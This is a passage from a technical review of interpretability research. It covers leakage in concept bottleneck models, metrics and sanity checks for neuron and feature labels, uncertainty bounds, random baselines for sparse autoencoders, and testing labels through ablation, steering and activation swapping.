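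Another approach limits how many concepts a prediction may use. The number of effective concepts (NEC) is the average number of nonzero weights per class. De Santis and colleagues object that an NEC of 5 with three classes leaves at most 15 concepts for the whole model, even if one class has many different appearances. Their number of contributing concepts (NCC) counts the concepts used within single predictions. A concept's contribution is the absolute value of its score times its weight, and the NCC is the fewest concepts needed to reach a set share of the total contribution, usually 95%. If four concepts contribute 6, 3, 0.6 and 0.4, the first three reach 96%, so the NCC is 3.

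These limits restrict leakage but don't measure how much remains. To measure that, we need to compare real concepts with random words under the same limit. In De Santis and colleagues' own model for CUB, real concepts gave higher accuracy than random words at an NCC of 3 to 5. From about 10 upwards, random words did nearly as well, so we can learn little about the concepts from accuracy at those levels.

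### An audit of bird classifiers

Most research on concept bottleneck models (CBMs) reports results on CUB, a dataset of bird images. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) examines how much of the reported accuracy the bird concepts can explain.

The usual training labels are the same for every image of a species. Koh and colleagues set them by majority vote over each species' images, so if most pictures of a species show its leg colour, every picture gets that label, even if the legs are out of view. These labels match the original annotations of the individual images only about 82% of the time. A model that scored only what is visible in each image would have a similar accuracy on them. The CBMs in the audit reached about 95%, which is possible only if they infer some concepts from the species.

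Saralajew and colleagues then trained classifiers on only the annotations of the individual images. The best one identified the species 37.5% of the time, whereas published CBMs exceed 70%. The 37.5% figure is not a strict ceiling, because a single annotator labelled each image, with some errors, and a picture can show degrees of a colour or shape that a yes-or-no label cannot record. But the gap is large enough to raise the question of where the CBMs' extra accuracy comes from.

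To find out, they trained concept layers on backbones that see patches of different sizes, and fitted a linear classifier to the concept scores alone:

| What the backbone sees | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy from concept scores |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 95.8% | 72.1% |
| Patches of 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4% | 42.8% |
| Patches of 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32.0% |
| Patches of 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2% | 15.9% |

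Going from the whole image to the largest patches lowers concept accuracy by 5 points but species accuracy by 29. Much of the class information in the scores therefore seems to come from outside the part of the bird that a concept describes. The comparison is inexact because the backbones differ in more than patch size, and small patches also hide real evidence about shapes and patterns.

Training the concept layer and the classifier together also adds leakage. With the 33-pixel patches, joint training raised species accuracy from 43% to 55% while concept accuracy fell from 90% to 71%.

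Small patches show where each score comes from. With species-level labels, the strongest patch lay near the correct part for 80% of the head concepts but only 18% of the body concepts. The model often used the head as evidence for the body, wings or tail, because the head is a good guide to the species and every image of a species has the same labels. Training on labels for individual images made the results more balanced, at 59% for the head and 46% for the body, although tail and leg concepts stayed below 10%.

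A concept embedding model represents each concept by both a score and a vector, but its classifier uses only the vectors. When Saralajew and colleagues trained one on labels for individual images, it identified 68% of the species, while a linear classifier using its visible scores identified 52%. In a version trained with species-level labels, blurring the part of the image that a concept describes lowered the concept's score by only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, but changed the predicted species in 19% of cases.

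### When a person corrects a concept score

The main practical argument for a CBM is that people can correct its concepts, but leakage can make those corrections cause errors. In the heron example, suppose someone confirms that the bird has long legs. In a Label-Free CBM, this sets the "long legs" score to the 95th percentile of the scores seen in training. If that value is 0.95, it lies on the stork side of the boundary, so the prediction changes to "stork" even though the person was right about the heron's legs.

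Skirzyński and colleagues measured the effect on synthetic pictures of robots, whose type depends on body parts such as feet and knees. They generated the robots themselves, so they knew every true concept value. When CLIP supplied the training labels, replacing every predicted concept with its true value lowered a Label-Free CBM's accuracy from 71.9% to 53.6%.

A control experiment points to leakage as the cause. The researchers fed back the model's own answers, rounded to yes or no, instead of the true values. Rounding discards the exact scores but leaves every answer the same. Across three concept lists produced with CLIP or a language model, accuracy on the affected robots still fell by 5 to 11 points, compared with 5 to 15 points for the true values. On two of the lists, accuracy fell by the same amount in both cases. In a CBM trained on correctly labelled concepts, feeding back the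 rounded answers did not change accuracy, while the true values raised it by 25 points.

The pattern was similar on real photographs of skin lesions and of 25 bird species:

| Images | Source of concept labels | No corrections | All concepts corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | Clinicians | 69.0% | 83.8% |
| Skin lesions | CLIP | 69.7% | 68.8% |
| Birds | Human annotators | 39.6% | 70.6% |
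| Birds | CLIP | 84.8% | 44.5% |

The bird results come from a single training run. For skin lesions, the CLIP version's net change is near zero, but its accuracy dips to 60.0% after one or two corrections, about as many as a busy clinician might make. On birds, the CLIP version is more than twice as accurate before anyone intervenes, so comparing accuracy without corrections would favour the model that people cannot correct.

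Park found the same contrast on CIFAR-10, where correcting 50 of the 143 concepts lowered Label-Free CBM's accuracy from 86.7% to 77.8% but raised a hard CBM's from 86.8% to 89.3%. The corrected values came from CLIP, so they might differ from what a person would enter. In Kalampalikis and colleagues' clothing experiment, the ordinary CBM's accuracy fell from 91% to 60% as corrections accumulated. The true concepts support an accuracy of 60% in that experiment.

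Large gains from correction are not always reassuring either. Park's latent class CBM updates the remaining concepts whenever a user corrects one, and on CUB five corrections raised its accuracy from 72% to 96.9%. However, the corrections were species-level labels, which are the same for every image of a species, so each one supplied information about the species that might not be visible in the photograph. A person working from the photograph would probably help less.

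Corrections also cannot supply a concept missing from the list. In one robot experiment, the concepts covered only the six foot types in the training data, and 40% of the test robots had other types. With every listed concept corrected, the CBM classified 77% of those robots correctly, compared with 92% of the rest.

The gain from correcting concepts also depends on who corrects them. Skirzyński and colleagues compared a simulated expert with a language model, each of which answered about 80% of the concept questions correctly. With accurately labelled concepts, the expert's answers achieved 42% of the gain from perfect corrections, while the language model's achieved only 11%. The language model did no better than chance at judging whether a robot had knees, the concept that most often needed correcting.

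### What the remedies fix

Hard concepts round each score to yes or no, which removes leakage through its exact size, such as the difference between 0.7 and 0.9. They passed Park's shuffling test, but that test is easy for them. Shuffled labels can't be predicted from the image, so a hard CBM learns to give much the same answers for every picture. With real labels, the model can still infer a "yes" from the species, and rounding doesn't remove that leakage. When Saralajew and colleagues rounded the scores of an ordinary CBM trained with species-level labels, a linear classifier's accuracy at predicting the species from them fell from 69.0% to 68.5%. With labels for individual images it fell from 57.2% to 52.1%, still well above 37.5%.

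Kalampalikis and colleagues instead restrict which concepts may influence which classes, so that "T-shirt", for example, depends only on "Tops". In the clothing experiment, this lowered accuracy to 57%, below the 60% limit, without making the concepts hard. Restricting only the relations among the concepts left a surplus of 30 points, or 8 when the values of mutually exclusive concepts also had to add up to a fixed total. The method requires a designer who knows which concepts should influence which classes, and they could measure a surplus on only one of their datasets, the clothing set with missing concepts.

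Visual grounding helps if the annotation covers all classes. The version of VLG-CBM that checks every image for every concept can no longer match an unrestricted classifier using one or two random words. It still reaches 69.1% on CUB with an NCC of 5, but it predicts its own concept labels poorly, with an average AUC of 0.62. Annotating ImageNet this way would take about 300 GPU-days. Restricting the model to small patches guarantees that a score comes from one place in the image, but the audit found that this place was often the bird's head when the concept described another part. Labels for individual images reduced that error, but they are expensive, and newer CBMs were designed to avoid them.

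A nonlinear encoder prevents the two layers from merging into one matrix, and Tapli and colleagues' experiment shows that the choice of concepts then affects accuracy. The experiment does not rule out leakage, however. Ordinary CBMs with soft concepts already apply a nonlinear sigmoid to their concept scores, and the one in the clothing experiment still had a surplus of 31 points. Tapli and colleagues also trained their final layer to imitate an unrestricted classifier, which raised accuracy on ImageNet100 from 82.3% to 85.5%. This training could reward the model for passing on extra class information, and they say that such models still need to be tested for leakage.

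De Santis and colleagues take the concepts from the backbone because they expect its own concepts to be easier to predict from its activations than ones a language model guessed. Their method, M-CBM, trains an SAE on those activations and shows GPT-4.1 ten images that activate each feature and ten that do not. GPT-4.1 proposes a name, then marks whether the named concept is present in up to 1,000 images. Discover-then-Name also builds its bottleneck from SAE features, but it uses their activations directly as concept scores. M-CBM instead trains a new concept layer on GPT-4.1's annotations, because De Santis and colleagues treat the name as a hypothesis about the feature.

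At an NCC of 5, M-CBM reached 73.7% accuracy on CUB, compared with 58.1% for Label-Free CBM and 76.7% for the unrestricted classifier. On ImageNet the figures were 72.2%, 62.2% and 76.2%. M-CBM also predicted its own concept labels much better than the grounded model did, with an average AUC of 0.90 on CUB. GPT-4.1 supplied the labels for this test too, so the score shows that the concepts are learnable and consistently applied, but not that the labels are correct. Leakage remains, since random words still give far better accuracy than chance. M-CBM's clearest benefit is that it can explain a prediction with a short list of concepts while losing little accuracy.

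When the concept list is incomplete, an accurate model may need information from outside it, according to an argument cited by Saralajew and colleagues. Kalampalikis and colleagues give that information a separate path, called a side-channel, from the image to the classifier. On the clothing pictures, the side-channel raised their model's accuracy from 57% to 92%. To keep the model from ignoring its concepts, they switch the side-channel off at random during training and measure how much of the predictive power comes from the concepts. Correcting a concept doesn't change the side-channel, so the more a model relies on the side-channel, the less a correction can affect its prediction.

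## Testing a label against inputs

We can treat a label as a prediction about inputs. If "dog" is the right label for a unit, pictures of dogs should activate it and other pictures should not. Oikarinen and colleagues showed that evaluations from 19 earlier studies all compare two lists of numbers, though they look very different. The studies used different metrics for the comparison, and the choice of metric can determine which label scores best.

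### Two lists and a metric

The activation vector lists the unit's activation on each input in a probing dataset. The concept vector lists the probability that the label's concept is present in each of those inputs. Those probabilities can come from dataset annotations, human raters, a model such as SigLIP, or the prompts given to an image generator. A metric then turns the two vectors into one score.

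Many metrics need yes-or-no values, so researchers count only the highest activations, such as the top 5%, as firing. Two of the simplest metrics are then

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{firing inputs with the concept}}{\text{all firing inputs}}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{\text{firing inputs with the concept}}{\text{all inputs with the concept}}.$$

Some papers swap the names "precision" and "recall" because they treat the unit as a detector of the concept, whereas here the concept predicts whether the unit fires. Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of inputs that both fire the unit and contain the concept, divided by the number that do either. The F1-score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and it always ranks labels in the same order as IoU.

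Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate the difference with a neuron that responds to pets. The probing dataset has six pictures, of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and the neuron fires on the dogs and the cat.

| Label | Recall | Precision | IoU | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.67 |

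The label "animal" has perfect recall because recall does not count the bear, the monkey and the flamingo, which do not make the unit fire. "Dog" and "cat" have perfect precision because precision does not count firing inputs that the label fails to cover. "Pet" scores higher than every other label only on IoU and F1.

A label can have perfect precision or perfect recall and still be wrong. "Snow" is too narrow for a neuron that responds to snow and dogs, but its precision could still be perfect, since every snow image might activate the neuron. If the images that most activate a carton neuron all contain cats, "cat" has perfect recall on those images, even though most other cat images leave the neuron inactive.

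### Sanity checks on 18 metrics

Oikarinen and colleagues tested which metrics can detect such errors by taking a suitable concept for each unit and corrupting its concept vector. Their missing-labels test changes a random half of the ones to zeros, which imitates a label that is too narrow. Their extra-labels test changes zeros to ones until the number of ones doubles, which imitates a label that is too broad.

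Either change should lower the score. A metric passed if its score fell by more than 0.001 of its range for over 90% of units in both tests. It also had to pass on simulated units that matched their concept perfectly. The real units came from eight settings, including image classifiers, a concept bottleneck model and GPT-2. The table gives the share of real units whose score fell:

| Metric | Missing labels | Extra labels | Passes |
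|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99% | 100% | yes |
| Cosine similarity | 99% | 99% | yes |
| AUPRC | 96% | 99% | yes |
| IoU | 94% | 100% | yes |
| F1-score | 94% | 100% | yes |
| Recall | 99% | 0% | no |
| Precision | 46% | 100% | no |
| Accuracy | 24% | 70% | no |
| AUC, unit as detector | 53% | 100% | no |
| Mean activation difference | 60% | 99% | no |
| Correlation, top and random inputs | 88% | 60% | no |

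AUPRC summarises precision and recall over all possible cutoffs on the concept scores. Of the 18 metrics, only the five marked "yes" passed. A score similar to the one CLIP-Dissect maximises gave inconclusive results, passing with some settings but not others.

Most of the failures come from rare concepts. Suppose a unit fires on 50 of 50,000 images, and a label covers exactly those 50. If we add 50 wrong images to the label, accuracy falls only from 1 to 0.999, because the unit and the label still agree on the other 49,950, while IoU falls from 1 to 0.5. The same five metrics passed when Oikarinen and colleagues replaced the random changes with narrower and broader classes from WordNet, a database of word meanings, which may be closer to the errors that labels really contain.

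Recall's failure matters in practice because researchers measure only recall when they show people a unit's top images and ask whether the label fits. Crowdworkers rated CLIP-Dissect, MILAN and Describe-and-Dissect this way, so their ratings could not penalise labels that were too broad. The method is popular partly because nobody has to judge the thousands of images that leave the unit inactive. Oikarinen and colleagues know of no human study that used a metric that passes both tests.

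Studies of language models often score a mixture of top-activating and random inputs instead. With 25 of each, even correlation failed the extra-labels test. If a label wrongly covers an extra 0.1% of inputs, a sample of 25 random inputs has only about a 2.5% chance of including any of them. Weighting the inputs to correct for the uneven sampling would remove the bias, but a small sample would still give a noisy score.

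Passing both tests is only a minimum requirement, so Oikarinen and colleagues also measured how well each metric separated right pairs of units and concepts from wrong ones. They took units with known concepts and scored every pairing of a unit and a candidate concept. On a scale from 0 to 1, correlation averaged 0.88, cosine similarity 0.87, AUPRC 0.84, IoU and F1 both 0.81, and recall 0.67. Most of these units were output neurons, so the ranking may differ for hidden ones.

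Cosine similarity can also favor a different label when a constant is added to every activation. The next layer could cancel such a constant, so it should not affect the label. Suppose a unit's activations on four images are (1, 0, 0, 0). Their cosine similarity is 1 with a concept present only in the first image and 0.5 with a concept present in all four. If we add 1 to every activation, the similarities become 0.76 and 0.94, and the concept that is always present becomes the closer match. In a test on a concept bottleneck model for birds, adding 1 to every activation lowered cosine similarity's score from 0.90 to 0.04 and left the other metrics' scores unchanged. Correlation avoids the problem because it subtracts the averages first.

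### Tests on generated images

A free-text label may have no matching annotations, but an image generator can make pictures of what it describes. *CoSy* generates 50 pictures from the label and compares the neuron's activations on them and on ordinary photographs. Its AUC is the probability that a generated picture activates the neuron more than a photograph does. Its mean activation difference (MAD) is the difference between the average activations on the two sets, measured in standard deviations of the activations on photographs.

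For output neurons of four classifiers, the true class names had an average AUC of 0.98 to 0.99, while random names averaged 0.44 to 0.49. The neurons also responded similarly to generated pictures and real photographs of the same class. These results are good evidence that the test can reject a label unrelated to the neuron.

Rejecting a label that is nearly right is harder. If a neuron responds to all dogs, pictures of beagles will activate it about as strongly as pictures of dogs in general, so "beagle" will have an AUC near 1. Both metrics in *CoSy* fail the missing-labels test for this reason. Oikarinen and colleagues explain that using generated pictures makes the concept vector incomplete, because photographs in the comparison set may contain the concept but still count as negatives. Metrics that are unaffected by missing labels keep this from lowering the score, but they also don't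 penalize labels that are too narrow.

The generator's abilities also affect the results. MILAN's average AUC across six networks was between 0.44 and 0.65, which is close to guessing. MILAN often produced descriptions that are hard to draw, such as "white areas" or "similar patterns", so the generator may have caused some of its low scores.

Papers on labelling still rely heavily on these tests. *LINE* (2026), which uses a language model to refine labels over several rounds, evaluates them with the AUC and MAD from *CoSy*. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) compares the labels of output neurons with their known class names, and uses a separate activation rate for earlier layers, which have no such names.

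Bouanani and colleagues' main test of contrastive labelling used average activation on generated pictures, which also cannot show whether a label is too narrow. For example, their method labelled a ResNet-50 neuron "thatch palm", while Linear Explanations chose "palm". They consider the narrower label more precise, but pictures of thatch palms cannot show whether other palms activate the neuron just as strongly.

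A better approach is to measure precision on generated pictures and recall on real data, then combine the two into an F1-score. In the pet example, "dog" would have a precision of 1 on generated pictures, but the cat that also activates the neuron would lower the label's recall. Oikarinen and colleagues found that other combinations can also work, provided that one metric detects labels that are too broad and the other detects labels that are too narrow.

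### How far a measured score can be off

Even a good metric only estimates how well a label fits, because it uses a sample of inputs. Yan and colleagues analyse the error by treating labelling as the inverse of machine learning. Training searches many possible networks for one that matches a given concept, such as "cat", on the training data, while labelling searches many concepts for one that matches a given unit on the probing data. Both searches can overfit because, with enough candidates, one may match the sample by luck and do worse on new inputs.

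Let the similarity be the share of inputs on which the unit and the concept agree. For one concept chosen in advance and $n$ independently drawn inputs, Hoeffding's inequality says that the measured share is off by $r$ or more with probability at most $2e^{-2nr^2}$. With $|C|$ candidates, the probability that at least one score is off by that much is at most $|C|$ times as large. If we set this equal to a small failure probability $\delta$ and solve for $r$, we get the margin of error behind the earlier guarantee:

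$$2|C|\,e^{-2nr^2} = \delta \quad\Longrightarrow\quad r = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2|C|/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

For 20,000 words and 95% confidence, the logarithm is $\ln(800{,}000) \approx 13.6$. With 10,000 images, $r$ is 0.026, so we can be 95% confident that every measured score is within about 0.03 of its true value.

IoU has a much wider margin because only inputs that activate the unit or contain the concept count towards $n$. With 100 such images, $r$ is 0.26, so a measured IoU of 0.30 is compatible with any true value from 0.04 to 0.56. If the unit rarely activates and the concept is rare, a dataset of 50,000 images could easily contain only 100 relevant ones. Reducing the margin to 0.026 would then take about five million images. Cutting the list from 20,000 words to 200 helps much less, lowering the margin only from 0.26 to 0.21.

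These are worst-case margins, and the typical error may be much smaller. The bound treats the words as unrelated, and Yan and colleagues note that using the relations between concepts might tighten it. They have no comparable formula for correlation, but its error also shrank roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ in their experiments.

Accuracy has the smallest margin of error for a rare concept because every input counts, but it is not very informative about such a concept. In one of the simulations, the unit fires on 5% of inputs and the concept is present in 0.1%, mostly when the unit fires. The two agree on 95.08% of inputs, but a concept that is never present would agree with the unit on 95%. The IoU is only 0.018 because the concept covers so little of the unit's activity.

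AUC has the opposite problem, since its margin is large for rare concepts. The margin depends on $\rho(1-\rho)n$, where $n$ is the number of inputs and $\rho$ is the share that contain the concept. If 0.1% of 50,000 images contain the concept, this quantity is about 50, and the margin for 20,000 words is 0.37. Generated images help because a researcher can make as many examples of a rare concept as needed, but they bring back the bias towards narrow labels.

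### Returning a set of labels

Yan and colleagues use a resampling method called the bootstrap to build their sets of candidate labels:

1. Draw a new dataset of the same size from the original one, with replacement, so that some images appear several times and others not at all.
2. Label the unit again and record the winner.
3. Repeat this 100 times and count how often each label wins.
4. Starting with the most frequent label, add labels to the set until together they account for at least 95 of the 100 runs.

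They compared the stability of two labelling methods on three networks. For this comparison, the sets had to cover 90% of the runs:

| Network | Method | Runs won by the top label | Labels in the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | CLIP-Dissect | 66.9% | 3.1 |
| ResNet-50 | Network Dissection | 79.2% | 2.1 |
| ViT-B/16 | CLIP-Dissect | 51.2% | 5.9 |
| ViT-B/16 | Network Dissection | 91.3% | 1.3 |
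| ConvNeXt-Base | CLIP-Dissect | 53.7% | 5.6 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | Network Dissection | 27.8% | 7.0 |

In a typical CLIP-Dissect run on ViT-B/16, the top label would change about half the time if we drew the images again. The bootstrap takes fairly little extra compute because the networks process each image only once. For CLIP-Dissect with 1,198 concepts, 100 runs took about 30% more time than computing the activations alone. With 20,000 words, the total time more than doubled.

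The guarantee is a lower limit on the probability that these sets contain the right concept. For the bound to guarantee that a single run picks the right label with 95% probability, that label must outscore the others by a margin of $2r$, or 0.52 for IoU with 100 relevant images. The shop-window neuron's best explanation had an IoU of only 0.093 before La Rosa and Gilpin added the missing terms, so its margin could not have reached 0.52.

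The proof also treats the runs as independent, although they all draw on the same original images. If those images are unrepresentative, almost every run can produce the same wrong label. For example, if nearly every spiderweb in the dataset has a spider in it, "spider" could be a very stable label for a web feature. A large set of labels is therefore good evidence that a label is uncertain, but a set with one label is weaker evidence that the label is right.

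### Shared errors between labelling and testing

The bound applies only to the true similarity on inputs like those in the probing dataset, not on others, such as scans from a hospital that the dataset does not cover. Oikarinen and colleagues cite earlier work on the language model BERT, in which neurons that looked interpretable on one dataset seemed to do something completely different on another. Testing a label on a second dataset is a simple way to guard against this.

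The concept vector can also be wrong. If SigLIP supplies it, the bound describes how well the unit matches SigLIP's scores for the concept, and adding images will not correct errors in those scores. In one comparison using 1,400 output units for ImageNet classes and broader categories, correlation became worse at separating right labels from wrong ones when SigLIP's scores replaced the true annotations, falling from 0.94 to 0.70.

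If similar models assign and test the labels, some of these errors may go undetected. Kazmierczak and colleagues found that CLIP tends to score "beak" highly for any bird, so a method that uses CLIP could label a bird neuron "beak". If SigLIP is used to test that label and makes the same mistake, its "beak" scores will also predict the neuron's activations well on new photographs. Bouanani and colleagues acknowledge that their method has the same blind spots as the CLIP model it uses. Human annotations of even a few hundred images could expose such an error, if some of the images show birds with hidden beaks.

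A method can also score higher because it optimises something close to the test metric. Bouanani and colleagues think this helps explain why Linear Explanations had the highest correlation with SigLIP scores in their tests. INVERT chooses labels by maximising AUC, and it had the highest or joint highest AUC on five of the six networks in *CoSy*, but CLIP-Dissect had a higher MAD than INVERT on five of the six. A lead on a single metric is therefore weak evidence that one method's labels are better.

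Comparing a label with a published explanation is not a safe substitute for testing it. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), Haklay, Prakash and colleagues had an AI agent explain parts of language models that researchers had already studied, then compared its explanations with the published ones. They found signs that the model behind the agent had memorised at least one published analysis, so the agent could match a published explanation by recalling the paper instead of by running a correct experiment.

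Some disagreements may also have arisen because the published label was inaccurate. Earlier work had labelled one attention head (a component that moves information between text positions) a "previous-token head". When Haklay and colleagues checked it on 150 examples from a broad text collection, the head gave the most attention to the previous token in only 42% of them. The label may still fit the head's behaviour on the earlier study's prompts, but it describes the head's general behaviour poorly.

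### Comparison with random networks and features

In the standard test for SAE features in language models, a language model writes a description of the feature from examples, then uses it to predict which new text sequences will activate the feature. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) defines the score as the share of correct predictions, which depends on how many of the test sequences activate the feature. If only 2% do, always predicting "inactive" would score 98%.

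Scoring descriptions of features from untrained networks shows how much of a score does not depend on what a network learned. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* finds that these descriptions score almost as well as those for trained networks. It suggests this happens because a random network may preserve sparse structure already in the text. If a random network's feature fires whenever a particular word appears, a description naming that word is accurate even though the network has learned nothing. A high score can therefore support a claim about what activates a feature without showing that the feature is part of a learned computation.

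*SAEBench* (2025), a collection of tests for SAEs, repeated the comparison on one layer of Pythia-1B. The SAEs from the trained model had only slightly higher description scores than those from the random one, but they did much better at sparse probing, which tests whether a few features are enough to predict a known concept. Sparse probing was therefore better at detecting the effect of training, at least in this model.

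Even when the network is fully trained, the SAE may be unreliable. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, compared trained SAEs with random baselines. The baselines nearly matched the trained SAEs on interpretability (0.87 versus 0.90) and sparse probing (0.69 versus 0.72). In a separate test on artificial data with known features, three of four SAE designs recovered only 7–9% of the true features, although they explained about 71% of the variance.

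These results show why an interpretability score should be compared with a random baseline. The score of 0.90 is only 0.03 above the baseline. This does not imply that every label for an SAE feature is wrong, since the random baselines may also contain directions that respond to something recognisable.

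## Testing a label by intervention

A unit can respond to exactly the inputs its label describes and still have an effect that the label does not predict. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) describes an SAE feature in layer 8 of a Gemma-2 model that fires on the word "primary". The unembedding also ranks "primary" as the feature's top token, so a test on inputs and a readout of the weights would both support the label. Strongly amplifying the feature, however, made the model write "school" over and over, as if the previous word had been "primary". The feature apparently records which word came last. More input data could not have revealed this, because it would show only when the feature fires, not how later layers use it.

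### Ablation, steering and swapping

Let $h$ be an activation and $d$ a labelled direction of length 1. There are three common ways to intervene on it:

- Ablation removes the direction from the activation: $h' = h - (d \cdot h)\,d$. If the label describes the unit's effect, behaviour that depends on the concept should weaken.
- Steering adds the direction: $h' = h + \alpha d$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. The concept should then influence the output on inputs where it was absent.
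- Swapping gives the direction the value it has on another input. With $h_A$ and $h_B$ as the activations on inputs A and B, the edited activation is $h_B' = h_B + (d \cdot h_A - d \cdot h_B)\,d$. The model should then treat B as if it had A's value of the concept.

For an SAE feature, researchers usually change the strength $z$ that the encoder computes and add the difference along the decoder vector. (The Jacobian lens swaps worked differently, exchanging the amounts of two word directions within a single activation.)

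Swapping, which replaces a unit's value with the value it has on another input, gives the most specific prediction. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) uses the prompt "The year after 2023 is", which a model completes with 2024. If a neuron carries the year that the model uses, giving it the value it has for the year 2000 should change the answer to 2001. Ablating the neuron could only make the answer worse, which would also happen if the neuron did something more general. Steering can push a unit to values that never occur in normal use, so it may show what the unit could do rather than what it does.

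### Explanations of GPT-2's neurons

Huang and colleagues tested descriptions that GPT-4 had written for about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL. They first checked 300 descriptions that had scored high in the original study. The neurons fired on 64% of the strings that matched their descriptions, and the descriptions covered only half of the strings that made the neurons fire.

For the causal test, they chose common concepts such as numbers, verbs and locations, and tasks that depend on them, such as naming a country's capital or putting a verb in the past tense. They ranked the neurons by GPT-4's score for a matching description, by how selectively each neuron fired on the relevant words, and at random. They then swapped the values of the top-ranked neurons between prompts and counted how often the output changed as expected.

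On most tasks, neurons chosen by their descriptions did no better than random ones. The exception was numbers, where they beat random neurons but did far worse than neurons chosen by selectivity. The test could detect causal effects, since swapping all the neurons worked on every task. In the first layer, the most selective 20% of neurons accounted for 80% of the effect.

The selectivity ranking had an advantage because it used activations on the test inputs, but this does not affect the comparison between GPT-4's descriptions and random choice. The study is therefore good evidence against using these descriptions to decide which neurons to edit. It is weaker evidence that any one description is false, because Huang and colleagues found no task where swapping a single neuron changed the model's behaviour. Even a correctly described neuron might have had too small an effect to detect.

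### Labels from inputs and labels from outputs

Gur-Arieh and colleagues asked whether descriptions based on outputs would do better. They compared three sources of evidence: the texts that activate a feature most, the feature's top and bottom tokens under the unembedding, and the tokens whose scores change most when the feature is amplified. GPT-4o mini turned each kind of evidence into a short description.

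In the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature according to its description and five that should not. The description passed if the first group had the higher average activation. In the output test, the model containing the feature continued three open-ended prompts, such as "I think", at four steering strengths, which gave 12 texts per feature. A judge then saw the description with three sets of texts, one from the described feature and two from random features, and had to pick the matching set.

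On residual-stream SAE features in Gemma-2-2B, descriptions based on activating texts passed the output test 49.2% of the time, compared with 56.5% for descriptions based on the unembedding and 54.9% for those based on amplification. Guessing would pass 33.3% of the time. The unembedding result is more impressive than the amplification result because its descriptions are predictions from the weights alone. Amplification produces both the evidence for the amplification descriptions and the texts that test them, although the prompts differ.

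Gur-Arieh and colleagues set the steering strengths so that every feature, including the random ones, changed the next-token probabilities by the same amounts. This prevented the judge from simply picking the most disrupted text. But with only two random features for comparison, an inaccurate label can still pass. A feature that promotes talk of commerce could pass with the label "war" if its texts mention trade wars and the random features' texts are about cooking and grammar.

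A feature's input and output descriptions can differ even when both are right. Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared the two descriptions for 100 features that had passed both tests. The descriptions were similar for 41 features and had no clear relation for 13. For 23, the output description was a more general version of the input description, and for another 23, the two described different but compatible aspects of the feature. Combining the descriptions from all three sources gave the best results on the output test.

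Output labels can also help find inputs that activate a feature. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took features that had never fired in a large text collection and built prompts from their output tokens and descriptions. These prompts activated 62% of the features in the residual stream, but only 9% of those in the feed-forward layers. A feature counted as activated if any of up to 1,600 prompts worked, so a success is weak evidence that the label describes what usually activates the feature.

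### Features that detect and features that steer

Arad and colleagues measured the two roles separately. A feature's input score is the share of its most strongly activating tokens that are among its top 20 tokens under the unembedding. For the output score, they amplified the feature on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and looked at whichever of those 20 tokens then ranked highest. If that token has rank $r$ and probability $p$, and the vocabulary has $|V|$ tokens, they compute

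$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right) p,$$

and the output score is the increase in $P$ caused by the amplification.

They scored 100 random features from every layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. In the first half of the network, input scores tended to be high and output scores close to zero. The pattern reversed in the last third, and both scores were low in the layers between. Few features scored high on both. The "primary" feature had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. A feature for "hair" in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Intervening on it at a moderate strength produced a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

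Features with high scores on both often promoted a word that follows their top token. For instance, amplifying a feature whose top token was "contact" made the model write about "lenses". The label "contact" may describe the feature's input well, but a user who expected the model to write about getting in touch with people would be surprised.

Choosing features by their output score improved steering. Without a filter, the steered texts contained an average of about 0.5 to 0.6 top tokens of the feature, and with an output score cutoff of 0.9 this rose to between 1.1 and 1.4. Random subsets of features of the same size brought no significant improvement. But the output score and this measure of success both count the same top tokens, so some agreement is expected.

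AxBench, a benchmark for steering, is a more independent test because it rates whether the text expresses the concept, reads fluently and follows the instruction. Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement over the benchmark's published results for SAEs. Much of this came from their rerun of the experiment, which scored higher than the published results even without a filter. Filtering raised the rerun's score from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored over 1.07.

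### Interpretable and steerable units in vision models

In *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025) measured how often a unit has both a good label and an effect that matches it. They trained an SAE with 65,536 units on the activations of a CLIP image encoder and used CLIP-Dissect to label each unit from a list of 1,197 visual concepts. They used the CLIP-Dissect similarity as the interpretability score.

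To measure steerability, they used LLaVA, a vision-language model that receives its visual input from this encoder. They gave it a blank white image, set one SAE unit to a fixed high value, and asked it to say in one word what the image showed. They then used a sentence-embedding model to score how similar that word was to the unit's label. They repeated the analysis with a second LLaVA model and with UnCLIP, which generates images.

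Kulkarni and colleagues counted a score as high if it was above average. The last column below shows the overlap we would expect if the two properties were unrelated, which is the product of the two separate shares:

| Steered model | High interpretability | High steerability | Both | Both, if unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 38.7% | 43.9% | 18.8% | 17.0% |
| LLaVA-MORE | 43.2% | 43.6% | 19.8% | 18.8% |
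| UnCLIP | 26.4% | 54.6% | 11.9% | 14.4% |

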